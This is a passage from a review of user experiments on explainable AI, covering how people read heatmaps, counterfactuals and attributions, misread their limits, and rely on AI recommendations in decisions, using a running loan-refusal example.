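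The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it's unclear whether the participants with poor heatmaps did badly because the heatmaps drew their attention to the wrong place or because the heatmaps didn't help. The experiment is good evidence that errors in a heatmap can prevent people from learning a rule, but a developer can't use it to determine how faithful the heatmaps in a particular product need to be.

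### Metric scores and human performance on photographs

Earlier researchers scored existing explanation methods on technical metrics, then checked whether people did better with the methods that scored higher.

Colin and colleagues ran a prediction experiment in 2021 with 1,150 participants and six attribution methods. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. The researchers divided the participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

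Heatmaps helped participants predict the model's output on two of the three tasks. The model that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a heatmap could reveal this. After the third round of training, participants who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, predicted the model correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. On the second task, which used two families of leaves, the best methods scored 1.13. On the third, which used kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped.

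Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, did not explain these differences, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox heatmaps failed because they show which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts. A highlighted ear, for example, does not show whether the model responds to its shape, size or colour. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though that pattern comes from only three tasks.

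The study also included heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model, and Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2024 review of user studies of heatmaps, repeats this conclusion. The study's results are less clear. The unrelated heatmaps scored 0.95 with the huskies and wolves and 0.94 with the foxes, but 1.02 with the leaves.

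In a related experiment, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. They saw each photograph, its label and the classifier's confidence. Because they saw the output, this was not forward simulation. On everyday photographs, people with only this information were right 72.4% of the time. Grad-CAM heatmaps made almost no difference (72.6%), while three similar training images with the same label raised accuracy to 76.1%. With dog breeds, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.2% when people saw the similar images, perhaps because lay people often cannot tell nearly identical breeds apart.

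Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well a heatmap matched a box drawn around the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so the scores barely predicted whether a heatmap would help. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object.

A smaller study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion after comparing Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in an experiment with 166 participants. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method depended on whether it was judged by participants' opinions, their performance or mathematical metrics.

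None of these studies could isolate the effect of faithfulness. Heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance, complexity and how much they highlight, and any of these could affect what people learn. For example, Grad-CAM's broad patches may be easier to read than scattered pixels. The methods' metric scores were often close together, so even a real benefit could have been too small to detect. Nguyen and colleagues calculated their correlations separately for each method, which avoids the problem of visual differences between methods, but their scores measured overlap with the object, and a model may rely on something else in the picture.

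The studies therefore don't contradict Baer and colleagues' result. The position of the highlight made a difference when it was the only thing that varied and it varied enough. When researchers choose between real methods, other effects may hide this one.

### Showing people the model itself

Forward simulation can also test whether people understand a model they can inspect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. The model multiplied each of an apartment's features by a weight and added the results, much as Ruth's lender does. It used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions almost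 always predicted the same price. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's price, then saw it and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

Prices are numbers, so there is no 50% baseline, and the researchers instead measured how far each guess was from the model's price. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights came closest. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Anyone can roughly work out a price from two weights, but eight require a lot of arithmetic. These results suggest that publishing a formula may not be enough for users to predict a model's output, even when the formula is only one line long.

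Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

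The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third, participants estimated the price before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference between the groups. Transparency did harm in this setting, but a fairly simple change to the interface could prevent it.

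*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found larger benefits from letting people experiment. Its 199 participants tried to understand an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some could change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed, while others could only browse fixed examples. Some people in each group also saw a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the 15 attributes the algorithm considered.

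Everyone then answered 12 questions. Five asked for a forward simulation, such as predicting which category the algorithm would put an applicant in. Four asked which change would help an applicant most. The other three concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, because most people would guess, even without having learned anything about the algorithm, that better grades improve an applicant's chances.

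| What participants had | Average correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 |
| Adjustable examples | 6.9 |
| Adjustable examples and chart | 7.5 |

The gain from fixed examples alone was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other three gains were statistically significant. People spent almost five minutes longer with adjustable examples than with fixed ones, and the extra time may explain part of the advantage of adjustable examples. Cheng and colleagues also say that participants used the interfaces to answer the questions, so some may have entered the details and read off the answer instead of predicting it. Looking up the answer would be just as good for someone like Ruth, if the lender let her do it.

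The adjustable examples also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. The chart improved their scores but did not have this effect. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm, and some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all.

### Counterfactuals that give a range

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found no such improvement in people's predictions. The experiment tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single point. For Ruth, one would be "If you earned between £42,000 and £46,000 and owed between £7,000 and £9,000, you would have got the loan." This is true of every combination within those ranges, including the least favourable, which scores exactly 50.

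The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model that used ten features. One group got interval counterfactuals, one got ordinary counterfactuals, one got SHAP scores and one got no explanation. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's price and any explanation before estimating the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the house and estimated both its true price and the model's price. They received the answers and any explanation afterwards.

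In the first part, people who saw interval counterfactuals estimated prices more accurately than the control group, which saw no explanations. The other two groups did not do significantly better than the control group. In the second part, which tested forward simulation, Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between any of the groups.

They still conclude that interval counterfactuals improve "model understanding", mainly because of the price estimates. The second part tests understanding more directly, and its results do not support this conclusion. Participants may have estimated prices better in the first part because they stayed closer to the model's price, which they could see. When participants later chose between estimating the price themselves and letting the model do it, the interval group chose the model more often than the control group did. The evidence that intervals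 are better than ordinary counterfactuals is also weak, since the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant.

This result is less encouraging than Cheng and colleagues' from 2019, but the tasks were different. Röber and colleagues' participants had to predict the exact price a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, would give, and each explanation showed only one way to lower that price by €50,000. Cheng and colleagues' participants answered multiple-choice questions about a linear model, and those who did best had been free to explore the model.

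### How people arrive at their predictions

Prediction scores alone do not explain why some people learn to predict a system while others given the same explanation do not. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*CoAX*, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI model's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five attributes. Some explanations were signed attributions, which show how strongly each attribute counts and towards which answer. Others were importance scores, which leave out any attribute that counts against the model's answer.

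The researchers turned the students' strategies into a computer model of how people remember and compare past cases. They then tested 335 other people online and worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. With importance scores on the screen, people varied a good deal:

| Strategy | Share of test sessions, across three datasets |
|---|---|
| Guess which answer each attribute favours, then weigh them up | 37–39% |
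| Watch the same few attributes every time and ignore the explanation | 22–35% |
| Find the attributes with the highest scores and recall similar cases | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores and ignore the attributes' values | 3–7% |

The first strategy generally worked best. The last strategy resembles how Baer and colleagues' participants described the heatmap and forgot about the curve. Random guessing best matched about 14% of people.

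With signed attributions on the screen, everyone else ended up adding the scores for each answer. They predicted the model well, but the scores nearly contain the answer, which is the same leak as in Ruth's attribution. When the researchers took the attributions away, only 32% to 65% of people kept working out the sums from memory, and the rest went back to watching a few attributes. Even so, people who had trained with either kind of explanation generally predicted the model better without it than people who had never had one. They had learned something they could apply to new cases, which Röber and colleagues' participants apparently had not.

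The strategies in the online study were inferred from 18 answers at a time, so the percentages are rough. The computer model fitted people's answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did. But on a measure that penalises complexity, a small neural network did better for people shown signed attributions (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using their model to generate hypotheses to test on people. One hypothesis would be that a short tutorial on weighing the scores could help those who otherwise ignore the explanation.

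## Experiments on whether users read explanations correctly

Someone may do badly at forward simulation because the explanation was poor or because they misread a good one. To find out which, researchers can ask people what they conclude from an explanation and check whether the explanation supports that conclusion. This tests understanding of the explanation rather than of the system. Ruth could read her attribution perfectly and still be unable to predict the lender's next decision, or know the lender's formula by heart and still misread the attribution.

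### Stated and unspecified information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish between what an explanation states and what it leaves unspecified. Stated information is anything a reader can confirm or rule out from the explanation alone. Unspecified information is relevant to the explanation but cannot be confirmed or ruled out from it. Readers may still believe they have found it there, which is an out-of-scope inference.

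| What Ruth receives | What it states | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: missed payments −15, income −5, debt −4, time in job −4 | Missed payments counted most against her, compared with the average applicant | Whether her score would rise or fall if one of these inputs increased |
| Counterfactual: with an income of £40,000 you would have got the loan | That income would have been enough if nothing else had changed | Which input counted most against her |
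| Global summary: income moves the score by 14 points on average, missed payments by 7 | Income matters more than missed payments across all applicants | Whether income raised or lowered her own score |

Missed payments lowered Ruth's score by 15 points and her income lowered it by only 5, but she could easily conclude from the counterfactual that income was the main reason for the refusal. The counterfactual mentions income because the lender picked it from four changes that would each have been enough.

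The attribution can lead to a different mistake, which is to think that a minus sign means an input is too low and needs to go up. That happens to be right for income but wrong for debt, because another £1,000 of debt would lower Ruth's score by 2 points. She would probably avoid the mistake with debt, since most people know that it counts against a borrower. But if the input were the number of credit accounts she has open, she might not know whether more or fewer would be better.

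An out-of-scope inference can turn out to be true, as the advice about income shows, but the reader had no good grounds for it. People often infer more than an ordinary explanation says, as Bob did when he worked out from Alice's answer that it had been sunny in Rome. His inference was safe because he knew what causes a tan. Few users know how an attribution method works, so their inferences are much less reliable.

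### Are the easiest explanations the most misleading?

Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a system that predicts someone's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which weights and adds up its inputs much as Ruth's lender does. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Both models are transparent, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful and that any misunderstanding came from how people read it.

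Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of how important each measurement is overall, a "decision surface" showing how one person's result changes as two measurements vary, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged one statement about information it included and one about information it left out, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, one statement was that the two measurements in the counterfactual were the most influential of all seven, and the right answer was "cannot infer".

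Participants judged the stated information correctly 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They judged unspecified information best with the counterfactual, but were right only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four.

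The researchers conclude that people over-read the easiest explanations to understand the most, but their evidence is mixed. People did over-read the decision surface and the importance chart more than the counterfactual. However, the model itself was the hardest to understand, and the regression results show no significant difference in over-reading between it and the two easiest explanations.

Some statements may also have been easier to believe than others. One statement about the importance chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would believe this from what they already know about health, even if they had not misread the chart. There is firmer evidence that understanding what an explanation states does not protect people from over-reading it. Participants who did well on the stated information were not significantly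 better at recognising what was unspecified.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With all four explanations, people who were right about stated information were more confident than people who were wrong. For unspecified information, people who were wrong were more confident, although the difference was significant only for the importance chart and the model itself. The researchers call this overconfidence. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since people who choose "cannot infer" may report feeling less sure. Still, a user's confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether an explanation supports their conclusion.

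### How readers fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out where such misreadings come from. A neural network had given Alex, an applicant for a higher credit-card limit, a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one applicant's score would change if a single input varied and the others stayed the same.

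After each explanation, participants answered the same four questions: which inputs had affected Alex's score most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

Participants generally read the stated information correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed and instead answered based on an assumption about how the explanation worked.

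| Explanation | Assumption | Participants who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An input's current contribution shows what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs that have to change are the most important ones | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | If an input has to go up, its current value must have lowered the score | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The slope or shape of a curve shows how important the input is | 9 of 9 |
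| ICE curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

One participant took three negative contributions to mean that the values "were low and we need to increase them". If Ruth made the same mistake, she would borrow more.

These assumptions are reasonable and sometimes correct. Ruth's income is higher in her counterfactual, and her actual income did lower her score compared with the average applicant. But if the lender compares her with the borrower who barely qualified for a loan, her income contributes +5, even though the counterfactual still includes a higher income.

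Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, after the software term "leaky abstraction". An explanation stays simple by hiding most of the details of how a method produced it. It becomes leaky when a reader needs one of those details to know whether a conclusion is valid, so whether an explanation is leaky depends on the reader's question. For example, Ruth can check that £40,000 would have been enough without knowing how the lender chose her counterfactual. She does need to know this if she wants to find out what counted most against her, because the lender could just as well have named her debt or her missed payments.

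### Supplying more explanations

People may misread an explanation because it lacks the information they want, so the interviewers tried two ways of supplying it. They first showed participants all three explanations side by side, which together answered all four questions. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One had inferred the ranking of inputs from the ICE curves and, when the attribution seemed to match, took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

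Participants then questioned a chatbot, which answered with a suitable explanation. This made the information easier to find but often left the misreading in place. One participant read an attribution, which ranks the inputs by importance, and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones, because nobody had pointed out that the counterfactual couldn't show this.

The nine interviews show that extra explanations can fail because people interpret the new explanation in light of what they already believe about the old one. Nine interviews are too few to establish how often extra explanations fail.

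### Pointing out the limits

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to correct a user's misreading of an explanation before offering another. When a user asks a question that the current explanation cannot answer, the chatbot tells them why, then supplies an explanation that can. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, while standard XAI methods compute the explanations.

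Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 316 participants, each of whom saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group also used a restricted chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative. The third used the full Navigator. Participants in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

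Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

| | Attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits pointed out | 49.7% | 34.3% |
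| Limits pointed out and a suitable explanation supplied | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Telling users about the explanations' limits raised their accuracy by 21.0 percentage points for attributions and 17.9 points for ICE curves. Also giving them a suitable explanation raised accuracy by a further 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 points for ICE curves. All four gains were statistically significant.

Participants apparently learned from the chatbots to distinguish the questions that the explanation answered from those it did not. With attributions, accuracy on the questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6% to 79.2% for the restricted chatbot and 80.4% for the full one. It should have fallen if participants had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

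In the experiment, people with a chatbot spent over five minutes longer on the study than people without one, so some of the first gain may come from extra practice. The two chatbot groups took about the same time, so the comparison between them is fairer. No group received a second explanation without a warning about the first, so the claim that extra explanations are not enough still depends on the nine interviews.

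The researchers had also given the Navigator a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about many of the same ones. The results may therefore overstate how well it would handle misreadings its designers had not anticipated. Even with the full Navigator, people missed about a third of the limits of attributions and nearly two-fifths of the limits of ICE curves.

### Feeling that one understands

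People who misread an explanation may see little reason to seek help, because they think they understand it. Psychologists call the more general tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how things work the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it, and then they rate their own knowledge lower.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in users of SHAP. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a researcher present by video, and another 107 online by themselves. Participants rated their understanding of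 the AI from 1 to 7 at several points.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of predicting the AI's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

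Guessing on the eight-question test would give an average of 1.86 correct answers. People who had a researcher present averaged 2.85, and the online group averaged 2.66. Both groups had learned something, but less than they believed. The first group lowered its ratings of its own understanding after writing an explanation. The online group, which had spent much less time exploring, lowered its ratings only after seeing the results.

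In a study by Chromik and colleagues, six participants thought aloud as they worked, and some drew general rules from a few cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, overlooking the effect of other facts about those borrowers. The study found that people understood the reasons for single estimates but struggled to judge how typical they were.

The results show that people overrated their understanding, but the explanations were probably not the main cause. The online group already rated its understanding 4.33 before seeing any explanations, and the explanations raised that rating by only 0.42. A test in which people get most answers wrong might lower anyone's rating, and no group took the test without first seeing explanations.

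### Experts misread explanations too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found similar problems among people who build machine-learning models for a living, so a lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain them. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with a tool for explaining it. Some used SHAP, and others used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM is an inspectable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, as the lender's formula does, but allows each contribution to follow a curve.

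The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age of some high earners to 38, which led the model to wrongly link that age to high income. Only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. One accepted the pattern with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

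Kaur and colleagues then asked 197 people with experience of machine learning what the numbers on the charts represented. For explanations of a single prediction, only 5.6% gave an accurate answer and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate one. More than half did not understand the chart at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions.

About half the respondents saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident in the explanations, and about as willing to put the model into use, as people who saw the real charts, even though the altered charts should have worried them.

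### Explanations with nothing in them

Some explanations look like reasons but give almost no information beyond the decision itself. For example, the lender might write to Ruth, "We refused your application because your score did not reach the level we require." Researchers call such explanations *placebic*, a term from a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people will accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience is small.

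Eiband and colleagues brought placebic explanations, which give no real information, to AI research in 2019 with a system that recommended healthy choices. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recount in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people trusted the system more when it gave a real explanation, and that a placebic one had the same effect. Other studies in their review found less of an effect. In one, by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

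Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran their own experiment, in which 189 people chose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group received a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third group saw only the correct answer. All three groups then took a test without help.

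People who had received useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people given placebic explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between the useful and placebic groups was significant (p = 0.0025). The difference between useful explanations and none was not quite significant (p = 0.073), although people with useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Even so, the useful and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations.

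This is good evidence that a satisfaction score can miss a real difference in what people learn, but people may still be able to tell the difference. Two of the three satisfaction questions asked whether participants had enjoyed the agent or working with it. When Shymanski and colleagues asked more directly whether the explanations had helped, the result was inconclusive. Placebic explanations also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did.

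The Navigator experiment suggests that being honest about an explanation's limits can lower its satisfaction ratings. After the restricted chatbot pointed out what the attributions left unspecified, people read them more accurately but rated them as less detailed. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might drop the warnings.

### How far design and training can help

A tutorial alone does not seem to be enough for users to read explanations correctly. Kaur and colleagues gave all their respondents one, but few could describe the charts correctly afterwards. More experience may help, since respondents who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the flawed model. In the 2024 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, more educated participants were better at recognising unspecified information. Neither finding shows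 that a training course would have the same effect, because people with more experience or education may differ in other ways.

Chromik and colleagues suggest that systems could test new users on their understanding of the AI and show them the results. Most of their participants said the procedure helped them judge how well they understood it. Such testing might at least make people more cautious, but the researchers did not check whether participants then read explanations more accurately.

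Respondents in Kaur and colleagues' study answered questions about the GAM charts more accurately than questions about the SHAP charts, and found the GAM charts less mentally demanding. This supports the case for inspectable models, although the charts also looked different, which may explain part of the result.

The remedy with the best evidence is telling people about an explanation's limits, but researchers disagree about when to do it. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards would list the limits in advance. Xuan and colleagues argue that an explanation has too many limits to list, so a system should mention only the one relevant to the user's question. None of these experiments compared the two approaches.

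A chatbot that waits for questions may not correct a user who has misread an explanation, because she may not think to ask one. The Navigator's participants had to ask at least ten questions before they could continue. If Ruth reads that an income of £40,000 would have got her the loan and concludes that her income was the main problem, she may never open the chatbot because she thinks she already has her answer. The lender may also not want to correct her if the misreading keeps her from disputing the missed payments.

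A letter like Ruth's has to include a warning with the explanation. A general note on what the explanation shows would probably not be enough, since the participants who had only such a note did worst. It would be more promising to name the likely mistake, with a sentence such as "This does not mean that your income was the main reason for our decision." The lender could test the wording by asking a few dozen people what the main reason was, with "cannot tell from this letter" as one of the possible answers.

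## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

A loan officer can read Ruth's attribution correctly and still not know whether to accept the refusal, because the lender's system makes mistakes. To test whether explanations help people spot such mistakes, researchers ask them to make decisions with and without explanations and compare how many they get right.

### How researchers measure reliance

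A typical experiment has three groups. One decides alone, one sees an AI's recommendation, and one sees the recommendation with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the two groups that see a recommendation. Comparing the explanation group with the group that decides alone would combine the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation.

Researchers also look at when people follow the AI:

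| | Person accepts the recommendation | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people accept. With only two possible answers, random guessing would produce an over-reliance rate of about 50%.

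These definitions depend on how things turn out, which can be unfair to the person deciding. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) imagine two loan applicants with identical files. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, although nothing in the files distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it is more likely than she is to be right, given what she knows at the time.

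A stricter test is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that several earlier experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate, but in each case the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. They would have done best by accepting every recommendation. In a task like this, an explanation will look helpful even if it only persuades people to follow the AI.

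### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group. The AI correctly judged 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and correctly answered 65% of the 20 logic questions. Participants earned an extra bonus for judging more than 90% of the reviews correctly, which they could not do by copying the AI.

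Everyone who got a recommendation also saw how confident the AI was. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by one of the researchers.

| Beer reviews | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
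| People with the recommendation, confidence and highlighted words | 88% |

People and the AI achieved complementary performance, but the highlights did not improve it. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and the result was the same in the other two tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. An explanation could therefore make people noticeably worse at catching errors without changing their overall accuracy.

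With book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to be more careful.

They also tried to improve the explanations in two ways. First, they highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but they did not become significantly more accurate, because disagreeing more helps only when the AI is wrong. Second, they had a person pick the highlights. More participants found these useful (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but their decisions were no better.

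People can over-rely on an AI's recommendation even without an explanation, so an explanation has to overcome the influence the recommendation already has. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions the AI got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made more mistakes when they saw a wrong suggestion than when they had no AI, whether the suggestion came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlights.

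### What the experiments show together

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They usually express each result as an effect size, *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

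Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

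Their finding about explanations comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. A more direct method is to pool only experiments that compared people given AI advice with explanations to people given the same kind of advice without them.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Compared with no support, AI advice with explanations had a moderate benefit (*g* = 0.52, 4,589 participants). Compared with AI advice alone, the benefit was only 0.09 (7,706 participants), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people with advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

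Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Researchers often had not described how they assigned people to groups. Without the high-risk studies, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no support did not show this pattern.

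The type of explanation did not significantly affect the results either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The averages are therefore little help in choosing which type of explanation to show loan officers.

Haag measured accuracy, so the analysis cannot show why explanations helped. People may have caught more of the AI's errors, or they may have followed the AI more often, which would raise accuracy if the AI was usually right. Bansal and colleagues' results make the second possibility a concern.

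### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Participants in most of these experiments never learned whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes explanations look less useful than they are. With feedback, people could learn over many cases which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined users learned to reject answers when punctuation was highlighted.

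Berger and colleagues reviewed Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found that only 10 included feedback. They compared effect sizes from experiments with and without feedback. A negative *g* means that people with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

| | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
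| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The result without feedback is clearly negative. The result with feedback is uncertain, because the interval includes zero and even a modest loss.

The comparison is also correlational. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the experiments with feedback may explain their better results. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. But in the list of studies in their supplement, only four papers combined feedback with explanations, too few to rule out other differences as the cause.

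One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' paper, in which participants learned after every question whether they were right. Participants with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, but those who had feedback and no explanations did just as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

Feedback may also be hard to provide outside an experiment. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether Ruth, who didn't get a loan, would have repaid it.

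### Explanations that make answers easier to check

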